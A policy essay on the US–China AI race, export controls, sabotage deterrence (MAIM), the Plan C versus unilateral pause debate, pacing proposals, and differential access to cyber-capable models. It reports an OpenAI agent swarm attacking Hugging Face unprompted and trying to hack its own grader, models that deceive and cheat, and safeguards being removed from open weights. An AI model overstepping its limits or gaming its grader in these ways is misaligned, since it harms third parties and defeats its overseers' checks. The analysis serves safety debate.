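A follower can also catch up by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. This is a quick way to copy what the leader's public models can already do, but it can't by itself put the follower ahead. It may also leave gaps in the follower's abilities. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's poor results at attacking software. American developers try to stop their models from helping with such attacks, so the models' answers would presumably include few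 good examples to learn from.

If the coalition keeps the best models private, it protects them from copying but also prevents most defenders from using them.

A rival that stole a model's weights would gain much more than it could from the model's answers. It would have the whole model, including the ability to do things the developer had trained it to refuse, and would need only enough chips to run it. One successful theft could erase a lead that years of export controls had preserved. Security at American AI companies is therefore as much a part of the strategy as chips are.

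Open-weight releases let others catch up along with China. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23 and published its weights on November 4. From that day, the American lead over any criminal who could rent enough computers was roughly the same as the lead over China. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. Users can also remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. If an American company published the weights of its own best model, the lead over criminals would vanish immediately. Open weights also have advantages, including for defenders.

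### How much of a coalition exists?

Allies have so far cooperated through separate arrangements, not as the bloc that Amodei describes. The Netherlands and Japan, which make some of the most important machines for producing chips, tightened their export rules in 2023 after American pressure. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a declaration on secure supply chains for chips and AI, with partners including Japan, South Korea and Britain. The declaration does not bind them to a common defense or common limits on how they use AI.

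Intelligence and testing agencies cooperate more closely. In April 2026 the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was months away, not years, according to Axios. British and American agencies also jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking ability, as described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). This work is useful because it gives allies a shared picture of the threat, but it doesn't commit any of them to denying China chips.

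The coalition also needs cooperation from countries that have not joined it. More than $3 billion of chips may have leaked through Malaysia, which is not an enemy of the United States, and the remote-access rule is largely about data centers in countries like it. Their governments bear part of the burden of American policy but have had little say in it.

The June suspension of foreign access to two Anthropic models gave allies reason to be wary of depending on the US for AI. Chinese open-weight models are the obvious alternative. They are a few months behind, but governments can run them on their own systems, and AISI notes that the supplier can't change or withdraw them afterwards.

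This weakens the incentive to join the coalition in Amodei's plan. When the lead is short, much of what a country gains by joining is access to AI a few months before it could download something similar for free. The offer would be worth more if the United States could promise not to withdraw it, or if the lead were much longer.

### Would China let the lead grow?

A longer lead would create its own problem. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals would sabotage any attempt to dominate the world through AI. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Eric Schmidt had recently co-written the Hoover Institution's call for "democratic advantage", so the argument comes from people who care who leads.

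They argue that China would have a reason to stop an American project to build superintelligence before it succeeded. China would be at the Americans' mercy if they kept control of the superintelligence, and in danger along with everyone else if they lost it. The United States would have the same reason to stop a Chinese project.

Stopping it would also be much easier than protecting it. Spies could recruit or blackmail an employee. Hackers could quietly corrupt a training run, which developers might mistake for an ordinary failure because training is unpredictable. If that didn't work, a rival could openly launch cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, use missiles. Burying the data center would take several extra years and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and would still leave it vulnerable to spies and hackers.

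Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Each side holds back because it expects the other to disable its project. Hendrycks and colleagues object mainly to a single American project modeled on the Manhattan Project, not to every effort to stay competitive. They support export controls, for example, and want chips kept away from terrorists. But their objection applies to Amodei's coalition, because it also seeks overwhelming military superiority.

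MAIM is in tension with the idea of defense first. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defenses, because a country that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise want understandings against fortifying data centers. A coalition that used AI to make its own computers almost impossible to hack would take away its rival's mildest means of sabotage, and might leave only missiles. The coalition could hardly avoid this, because the same security keeps criminals from stealing the weights.

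The argument depends on rivals being able to tell when a project has become dangerous. Satellite images can show a large data center, but not whether it is serving customers or training a superintelligence. Even people with inside access find AI progress hard to judge. METR reports that much of the evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and the company's researchers remained very uncertain about it. A foreign intelligence agency would know less and might have only a few months to decide. It could miss a real bid for dominance or attack a company that wasn't making one. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections to reduce this danger, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is following the rules, but rivals would first have to agree on those rules.

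Escalation is an even more serious worry. A missile attack on an American data center would be an act of war against a nuclear power. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary, and they want each side to state in advance how it would respond to each kind of attack. But secret sabotage does little to deter a government that never notices it, and may only delay the work. Stuxnet, their example, damaged Iran's centrifuges without ending its nuclear program. If sabotage failed, a rival would have to choose between accepting defeat and risking a much larger conflict.

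That makes the threat hard to believe when the lead is small. A government four to seven months behind can train better models, copy American ones or try to steal them, all safer than bombing a data center. It would have more reason to attack if the lead became long enough to be decisive and it saw no other way to catch up. So the objection is weak against the late-2026 lead but much stronger against the one Amodei wants.

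China might also respond by moving against Taiwan rather than a data center. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Chinese leaders might do this if they believed American companies were close to human-level AI, to act before the advantage became permanent. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so a war there would cripple American AI development. It would also hurt China, whose economy is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supply as the American one, by the measure Stewart reports. That exposure gives China a good reason not to attack in ordinary times, but it might matter little to leaders who thought they were about to lose everything.

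## Should careful developers race ahead or stop?

The entente strategy relies on governments to control exports and command armies. An AI company that worries about safety could try something similar by itself, getting ahead of less careful rivals and using its lead to make its AI safe before they caught up. In autumn 2026, people who had long agreed about the dangers of AI fell out over whether such a company should keep going or stop.

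### Plan C and SURA

In *Against SURA*, Scott Alexander (2026), an influential blogger who helped write the *AI 2027* scenario, defended keeping the company's version available as a backup. He sorts plans for surviving advanced AI into two groups. Plan A is a global pause on AI development, preferably for decades, while researchers work out how to align AI or governments find ways to make the pause last. Plan C applies if there is no global pause. The safety-minded companies then pause together for as long as they stay ahead of the best of the other companies, and spend the time on alignment research. Alexander calls this "burning the lead". Just before a less careful company would overtake them, they release a superintelligence that they hope is aligned.

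They wait so long because they want to do the research with AI on the brink of superintelligence. Alexander admits this is dangerous, but he can't think of a much better plan if the race continues.

Alexander takes the letters from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, but simplifies its list. His Plan A includes the group's Plans A and S, while his Plan C includes its Plans B, C+, C and part of D. The group released a detailed scenario for its own Plan A on July 9, 2026 (Larsen 2026, *Plan A*). Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had already used the letters in October 2025, in a list of plans from A to D ordered by how much political will each one needed. In Greenblatt's Plan B, the American government helps to gain time, while in his Plan C the leading company has to use up its own lead. Alexander's Plan C combines the two, but the difference matters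 because a government, unlike a company, can slow down foreign rivals.

Alexander opposes a view he calls SURA, or "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Its supporters, as he describes them, think a safety-minded company must stop even if its competitors carry on. They also think the company's employees should quit, including those who work on alignment, and that a safety-minded country should restrict AI whatever other countries do.

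Alexander still prefers Plan A. He writes that until about 2023, most people in AI safety thought a global pause was unlikely and prepared for Plan C. Public alarm after ChatGPT made a pause look more achievable, and he thinks many of them then overreacted and now want to give up Plan C for a tiny improvement, or none, in the odds of Plan A. He argues that if the careful people leave and the pause never comes, the careless companies will build superintelligence without them.

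Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees that Plan A may well fail and that people should prepare for that, which he considers Alexander's strongest point. But he doesn't think everyone has to prepare for both plans, since some people can campaign for a pause while others get ready for Plan C. He also expects reasonable forms of SURA to help even Plan C, though he isn't sure. For instance, a well-publicized resignation might frighten the remaining managers into being more careful. He argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everybody needs an extremely good reason not to stop.

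Part of the disagreement is about a position that few people may hold. Alexander defines SURA as having no plan for what happens if the race continues. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a pause that includes such a plan. A leading company would announce that it has stopped capability research, on terms it sets for itself, and invite others to do the same. It would move its staff to alignment and products instead of firing them, and would start training again if the others didn't follow.

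This would avoid most of what Alexander fears, because the company would keep its people and could return to the race. The weak point is the decision to resume. Rivals might slow down a little, or say that they had, and the company would have to decide whether that counted. Geoffrey Irving acknowledges that companies seldom act on such ambiguous evidence.

### What Plan C takes for granted

For Plan C to work, four things have to be true:

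1. Developers can align a superintelligence in the time they have.
2. They can stop making AI more capable while they continue to make it safer.
3. They keep control of the AI, and of their own company, under great pressure.
4. When the moment comes, they use the lead for safety as they promised.

American companies were only about four to seven months ahead of Chinese ones in late 2026, so a pause that used up their lead would be short by almost anyone's standards. Dario Amodei thinks that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small, even with AI speeding up the research. All of the leading American companies would have to join the pause to get even those few months. If one refused, the pause could last only until that company caught up. Alexander would reply that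 alignment research goes much faster with the help of AI that is close to superintelligence. It might, but the researchers would then depend on the work of an AI whose alignment they are still trying to establish.

Separating safety from capability is easier in theory than inside a company. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, distinguishes "capability restraint", the ability to hold AI development back, from progress in safety. The distinction is useful, but the same work often advances both safety and capability. An AI that follows instructions more reliably is safer and also sells better, and an AI that can do alignment research can probably design its successor too.

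A partial stop may achieve very little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a six-week delay to a pretraining run, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days if the company continued its other research. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. A real pause would therefore have to cover experiments and the company's internal use of AI, which outsiders can hardly see.

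AI companies had a poor record of controlling their systems in 2026. During a test in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. They also tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei writes that similar but less serious incidents happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Under Plan C, companies would run much more capable AI privately for months and rely on it heavily. They would also have to protect the weights from theft and stay on good terms with a government that had already made Anthropic cut off its foreign users in June.

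Whether they would keep the promise is the hardest part to test in advance. Nothing obliges a company to use up its lead, and the "last possible moment" is a guess about how fast its rivals are moving. If a company four months ahead misjudges that moment by a month, it either wastes a quarter of its lead or loses the race. Its investors and perhaps its government would urge it to release the AI early. Outside inspectors could at least report it if the company broke the promise.

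These conditions all have to hold together. If each has a 75 percent chance, given that the ones before it hold, then Plan C works about 32 percent of the time. Whether that is good enough depends on the alternative. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is *a* if the careful companies stop and others carry on, *b* if the careful companies race and Plan C works, and *c* if they race and it fails. Racing is the safer choice only if the chance that Plan C works is greater than

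(*c* − *a*) / (*c* − *b*)

With *a* at 50 percent, *b* at 30 and *c* at 60, the required chance is one in three, so a 32 percent chance falls just short. The value of *c* is higher than *a* because racing brings superintelligence sooner and leaves everyone less time. These numbers are invented, and with slightly different ones racing would be the better choice. If *c* is no higher than *a*, for example, the careful companies lose nothing by trying. If stopping would make a global pause more likely, then *a* is lower and the case for racing is weaker.

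### When everyone follows Plan C

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) objects to Plan C even when the people following it mean well, and he uses Alexander's own earlier writing against him. In an essay from the 2010s, Alexander distinguished symmetric weapons, such as violence, which work equally well for good and bad people, from asymmetric weapons, such as logical debate, which favor whoever is right. Buterin draws from this the general rule that people should behave in ways that would improve the world if everyone did the same. Being first to superintelligence is a symmetric weapon because it works for anybody who gets there, and most people who try will think they are the good side.

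He therefore sees little practical difference between Plan C and an openly nationalist plan for American dominance, although he finds Alexander's tone far more thoughtful. Under both plans, a group that considers itself good builds something dangerous as fast as possible so that worse people don't get it first. He says he has only medium confidence in any of this.

Buterin thinks that Plan C could also breed mistrust between safety-focused developers, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). If two companies both follow Plan C and each believes the other is a bit less careful, each will see the other as a rival it has to beat. Neither will pause first, and both can point to the other's progress as the reason, so Plan C would not change how they behave. A Chinese developer could also follow the plan and treat American companies as the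 careless competitors.

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's answer at length. He accepts that the careful companies might fail to agree on a pause, but he denies that the better side should give up whenever bargaining fails. He wishes there were no wars, yet he wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender or its good soldiers to desert. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but he doesn't want any country to disarm while its enemies stay armed.

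Alexander recommends that companies seek a mutual pause first and compete only if the others refuse, which is different from "I win or nobody does." His answer is hard to dismiss because everyone could follow this rule with fairly good results, so it seems to pass Buterin's own test. But it passes only if companies try hard to get the pause and would accept a fair offer. A company that mentions a pause in its essays while training its next model as fast as it can is not following the rule.

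Ben Pace thinks Alexander's analogies leave out that the weapon endangers everyone, including its owner. He compares the careful company to a militia in Mexico that plans to overthrow the government before the drug cartels do, arrest the cartels, and then restore democracy. The government would have good reason to arrest the militia too. In another example, people build a rival to a social network that is killing its users. Their network is just as deadly, but they intend to fix it once everybody has joined.

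Which analogies fit depends on how much safer the careful company's AI is. The company resembles Ukraine if its AI is far less likely to escape human control, and the militia if its AI is almost as dangerous as a competitor's. The incidents of 2026 are some evidence for Pace, because they happened at companies with very different reputations, though Amodei considers OpenAI's the worst. The company's staff are also poor judges of how much safer its AI is, since they joined partly because they thought it was the responsible company.

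Buterin would rather strengthen defenses widely than rely on one developer's lead. He also favors broad access to open-weight models and has suggested splitting a powerful model's weights among several holders. The hardware switch he proposes would at least stop all the competing developers at the same time.

### Why Amodei wants to slow down

Many of the people building frontier AI had already said they wanted a way to slow its development. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July and signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, warns that automated AI research could push progress beyond human understanding or control. The signatories, who include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, ask the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

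They wanted the option to slow down, rather than a slowdown, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally, which is a fair description of the problem SURA faces. Ilya Sutskever, the head of Safe Superintelligence, added that pacing works only if it is international, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

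In September, Amodei (2026) went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a determined group of misaligned agents would do. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over the entire internet by infecting its computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

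Amodei saw little point in the pause that some researchers called for in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling dangerous AI. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 models could deceive people, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could study those behaviors directly. Alexander gives a similar reason for developers to wait until late before using their lead over competitors to slow down, but Amodei thinks the time to use it has already begun.

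His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the same sort of continuing access that employees have. They check its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some forms of agreement between competitors are legally difficult, so governments would have to help.
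- Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

The evaluators would help with the fourth condition of Plan C because they could see whether a company was keeping its promises, but they could not force it to do so.

Amodei described the legislation in more detail in a second part, published on November 30. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists its five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. The speed limit, the most specific of these, would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily.

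Lifland's group estimated that a 60-to-90-day wait, if it began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, would delay AI capable of fully automating AI research by about two months. It would delay AI capable of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14 days would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively, if companies followed the rule throughout the period of rapid progress. The group stresses that all of these figures are very uncertain.

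### Slowing down without losing to China

Amodei still wants to stay ahead of China. In the second part he again rejects a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He tries to reconcile staying ahead with safety by slowing down instead of stopping. If the companies in democracies slow down together, none of them loses its place to another, and he thinks the United States can also keep its lead.

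That is plausible for a small delay. A two-month delay would use up about a quarter to a half of a four-to-seven-month lead. But if Chinese developers did not slow down, a delay of three and a half to five months would leave the Americans three and a half months ahead at best and a month behind at worst. The actual loss might be smaller because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and would have less to copy.

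The "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes to gain is longer than the whole lead. Gaining it would require China to slow down too, or chip controls that work much better than the existing ones. Lifland makes this criticism and says the second essay rarely mentions international coordination. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate hard for a joint slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the United States could manage without losing. Amodei treats agreement with China as desirable but difficult, while Lifland thinks a long enough slowdown is probably impossible without it.

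### Agreeing on what to limit

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise, but developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reported that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

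They suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* words or pieces of words, it is

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*), with *n* = *N*

where each *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. If a model gives two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4. It was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would say how low a company could go. OpenAI also published the perplexity of its own base models over time, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, notes. A base model is one that has finished pretraining but not the later stages.

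Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets a reward for succeeding. This can make the model a much better programmer or hacker without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit and still build the kind of agents that attacked Hugging Face.

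Kaplan's objection is a convincing argument against using perplexity as the only limit. Perplexity could still be useful as one measure among several, particularly because companies can calculate it without agreeing on what counts as dangerous. Lifland would instead cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge safety, but researchers learn to do more with the same chips, so the cap would have to keep falling.

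### Does a lead make it easier to stop?

Plan C assumes that being ahead gives a company room to be careful. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, puts this in economic terms. Monitoring and delays are expensive, so companies need a lead and some market power to afford them. If the leaders stopped, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would take greater risks. (The post has a sponsor, the AI company Mechanize, though Nicholas Decker says his views are independent.)

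But a leader also has more to lose by pausing than a company in fourth place, which gives up little because it probably wasn't going to win. The leader gives up customers, investment and perhaps the chance to shape the whole future. These stakes grow as superintelligence gets closer, so the temptation to continue would be strongest just when Plan C requires the company to stop.

How much a developer gives up by slowing down depends largely on why it wants a lead. If all that matters is finishing first, a company six months ahead can spend five of them on safety and lose nothing. If every month ahead brings in revenue, or the military superiority that the entente strategy calls for, then every month of caution gives up some of that benefit. AI companies and governments plainly value a lead for these other reasons too. The leaders' behavior so far fits this. They have been willing to call for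 collective restraint, but the waiting period Anthropic adopted by itself is 14 days.

A lead is most useful for the kind of pause Irving describes. A company six months ahead could pause for two months, see whether anyone followed, and still be four months ahead if nobody did. A company only three weeks ahead could not risk this. The leader could also try it before AI was close to superintelligence.

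## How are cyber defenders being given a head start?

Plan C would use a lead to slow down. AI developers have also tried a simpler use of a lead, called differential access, in which vetted cyber defenders get a capable model earlier, or with fewer restrictions, than everyone else. The aim is to let defenders work with the model before attackers have anything like it. How much this helps depends on how long it takes to fix a security flaw.

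### From a flaw to an installed fix

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use. Getting rid of one takes five steps:

1. Somebody finds a suspicious piece of code.
2. They confirm that the flaw is real, usually by making an input that crashes the program.
3. They tell the program's maintainers privately and keep the details secret until there is a fix.
4. Somebody writes a patch and checks that it removes the flaw without breaking anything else.
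5. Everyone who runs the program installs the new version.

AI has most changed the first step, finding flaws. Older tools do this by fuzzing, which means feeding a program enormous numbers of odd inputs and waiting for a crash. A fuzzer can run a faulty line many times without supplying the input that triggers the flaw. A language model can read the code and work out that input. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the example of FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video. Claude Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of FFmpeg code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

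AI can also help with the second step by writing an input meant to crash the program and running it. Maintainers then don't have to sort real flaws from false alarms.

The third step still depends on people, since somebody has to read each report and decide how urgent it is. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, many of the flaws it had found did not yet have a fix, so the company published cryptographic hashes of their details. Anthropic can later use a hash to prove that it knew about a flaw in April, but nobody can work out the flaw from the hash.

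Writing a patch can be hard because a program often crashes in a different part of the code from the mistake that caused the crash. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) describes one such case handled by CodeMender, Google's patching agent. The crash report showed a program writing past the end of a block of memory, but the cause was an error elsewhere in how the program tracked nested elements in a file. CodeMender traces such causes with a debugger and a code browser. It then tests its patch, and a language model compares the old and new code for unintended changes.

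AI helps least with the last step, installing the patch. A phone can update itself overnight, but a hospital may have to test a new version before installing it on a scanner. Delays are risky because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw once a patch is published. A joint report by three security organizations, cited by CyberScoop, concluded that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI to exploit flaws faster than anyone can patch them. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws, rather than finding them.

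### Why the same skill serves attackers

An attacker needs only the first two steps, while a defender needs all five. O'Shei (2026) writes in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that finding a flaw in system code takes exactly the same reasoning as writing an exploit, the code that uses the flaw to break in. The crashing input that convinces a maintainer the flaw is real is often an early version of an exploit.

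OpenAI published an example involving a known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. When a user asked for a working exploit, the ordinary version of GPT-5.5 refused and offered to write a scanner for vulnerable versions of React instead. The version for verified defenders built a vulnerable test server and an exploit to use against it. Defenders want working exploits because they need to know whether a flaw is dangerous and whether their fix stops the attack.

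AI models have become very good at security work. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that OpenAI's specialized security model reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for 948 of them. A developer can hardly make such a model less dangerous without also making it less useful for defense, so it has to decide who may use the model.

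### A public contest

DARPA, the American military's research agency, tested most of this process in public before Anthropic and OpenAI set up their programs. Its AI Cyber Challenge ran from 2023 to 2025. Forty-two teams competed, and seven reached the final. Each finalist built a system that had to work for about 143 hours without human help, using $85,000 of computing power and $50,000 of language model credits. The organizers hid 63 flaws in real open-source programs (Zhang, Park and colleagues, *SoK*, 2026). They wrote most of them by hand so that the language models could not have seen them in training.

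The scoring rewarded fixing flaws more than finding them. A patch earned 3 to 6 points, and a proof that a flaw existed earned 1 or 2. Late answers earned fewer points. The organizers tested every patch against the crashing inputs from all seven teams, so a patch that blocked only one way of triggering the flaw was likely to fail.

Together, the systems found 54 of the 63 flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. CyberScoop reported that the systems patched 11 of the 12 in Java programs but none of the 6 in C programs. That was a serious weakness, because most of the world's operating systems are written in C.

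DARPA arranged for all seven finalists to release their systems as open-source software, which both attackers and defenders can use. This was a reasonable choice in 2025, when the systems still relied on test entry points that came with each program. By April 2026, Anthropic had a model that it thought was too dangerous to release openly.

### The idea of differential access

Policy researchers had already proposed an option between publishing such a tool and withholding it, which they called "differential access". In an article for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, they say they coined the term in a 2025 report.

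Under this approach, developers would restrict access to a model more tightly the more dangerous it is. A developer would encourage everyone to use a weak model, give a stronger one to users it has checked and continues to monitor, and reserve the most dangerous for very few users. Those few should include some defenders. Otherwise, defenders would have to work without such a model against attackers who had stolen a similar one, built their own or downloaded a free one.

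The developer would choose defenders according to how much depends on them and whether they can use the model securely. These criteria often conflict. A small water company may be essential to its town but have nobody who could run a powerful hacking model safely. It might be better off if the maker of its control software got the model, or if a trusted organization used the model to test the company's systems.

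### Who gets in

Anthropic started with fairly strict limits on access. In April 2026, through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave Mythos Preview to 11 large partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. In June it added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic looked for organizations whose software many others depend on, and estimated that for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

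OpenAI started from a different principle, writing in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It had launched its Trusted Access for Cyber program in February and was now expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Applicants could verify their identity with a photo of a government ID. But the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that the best security tools still required a separate application, and he doubted that OpenAI's approach was very different from Anthropic's.

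Google uses one AI agent, Big Sleep, to find software flaws and another, CodeMender, to patch them. According to SecurityWeek, Big Sleep found a critical flaw in the database program SQLite in time to thwart attackers. As of October 2025, Google ran CodeMender itself, and its researchers reviewed every patch before sending it to the software's maintainers. Google therefore had no outside users to vet, but it decided which programs to repair, and it could send out patches only as fast as its staff could review them. It hoped to offer CodeMender to all software developers later.

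CodeMender also rewrites old code so that a whole class of flaws becomes harmless. For example, it added automatic checks to parts of the image library libwebp to stop the program from reading or writing outside a block of memory. Attackers had used a flaw of this kind in libwebp to break into iPhones.

### Terms and monitoring

By autumn the Anthropic and OpenAI programs looked much more alike. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of access, all of which now include Mythos models:

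- Defense Access is for security teams, maintainers and independent researchers. It covers work such as analyzing malware and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Anthropic aims to answer applications within two days.
- Red Team Access is for organizations that attack systems with the owner's permission. They have to document their work, and up to 75 people in each can use the model.
- Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

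Since August, OpenAI has offered two levels of access under the name Daybreak. Blue is meant for most defenders and lets them scan code and test patches, while Red is meant for advanced research. For the most sensitive work, Blue members get hardly more help than the public does. When OpenAI tested how often its models would carry out advanced security tasks, the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of the requests, the Blue version 2 percent, and Red's specialized model 95 percent, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026).

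OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on November 5, at first to only a small number of approved customers (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). It had rated the model's hacking ability as Critical, a level above its predecessor's, and planned to extend access to all Red customers later. OpenAI therefore now decides centrally who gets access to its strongest security model first.

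Both companies keep monitoring users after admitting them. Anthropic stores participants' data to look for misuse, though it exempts some organizations. SecurityBrief UK reports that OpenAI monitors its users, restricts what they may do and requires legal attestations. OpenAI may also limit access for customers whose activity it cannot see. The stored data would be valuable to a thief because it can include details of unfixed flaws.

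A criminal who took over a defender's account would gain access to the model, so both companies also have rules for securing accounts. OpenAI has required individual members to use a physical security key since September 1, according to National CIO Review's *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI*. Anthropic requires members to replace the digital keys that connect their software to the model at least every seven days, and plans stricter rules from December 15.

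Anthropic has also widened access without letting more people talk to the unrestricted model. In June it released Fable 5, a public version that blocks security work attackers could also use. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a further step in August. Business customers could have Mythos 5 scan code they own, and security companies could start building it into their products. Customers receive a list of flaws or a suggested patch but cannot ask for an exploit. This resembles Google's method, except that customers choose what to scan. A list of unfixed flaws is still useful to an attacker, so the method is safest when customers can scan only their own code.

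### How long the head start lasted

Anthropic was in a hurry because it expected attackers to catch up. In April it warned that securing the world's software might take years, while AI would probably advance substantially within months. In June it said it expected many other AI companies to have models in the same class as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months (between December 2026 and June 2027). Those companies could then release them without safeguards against misuse.

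The first such release came slightly earlier than that. On November 4, five months after Anthropic made its forecast, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI rated about as good at breaking into simulated networks as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. In August, OpenAI had delayed its next model, Astra, after it reached critical hacking abilities in testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

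Part of the forecast is still unresolved, because two rivals do not amount to "many". Mythos may also still be better at finding new flaws in well-tested programs, which is a different task from breaking into simulated networks. But a single free model with these abilities is enough to make them available to attackers.

By this measure, Glasswing's first partners had a head start of just under seven months, and the organizations that joined in June had five months. An independent researcher who first got Mythos through the October program had about four weeks.

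### Speed and coverage

How much a head start achieves depends on how much software it covers, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose defenders in a program have nine months and fix half of the remaining flaws in the software it covers every three months. At the end, 12.5 percent of those flaws are still open. But if the program covers only 30 percent of all software and nobody fixes anything in the rest, about 74 percent of all flaws are still open.

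In general, if a program covers a share *c* of software, the head start lasts *t* months and defenders need *h* months to fix half of the remaining flaws, then

share still open = (1 − *c*) + *c* × (1/2)^(*t*/*h*)

This assumes that flaws are spread evenly across software and that no new ones appear. A few cases show which improvements matter most:

| Software covered | Time to fix half | Head start | Flaws still open |
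|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 months | 9 months | 74% |
| 30% | 3 months | 12 months | 72% |
| 30% | 1.5 months | 9 months | 70% |
| 60% | 3 months | 9 months | 48% |
| 90% | 3 months | 9 months | 21% |
| 90% | 1.5 months | 9 months | 11% |

When a program covers 30 percent of software, three more months of head start close less than 2 percent of all flaws, and repairing flaws twice as fast closes only about 3 percent. Even infinitely fast repairs would leave 70 percent open. Doubling the coverage closes far more. Speed becomes important once most software is covered. At 90 percent coverage, working twice as fast nearly halves the number of flaws left open. A developer with a small program should therefore cover more software before trying to lengthen the head start, provided that it can do so without giving attackers access.

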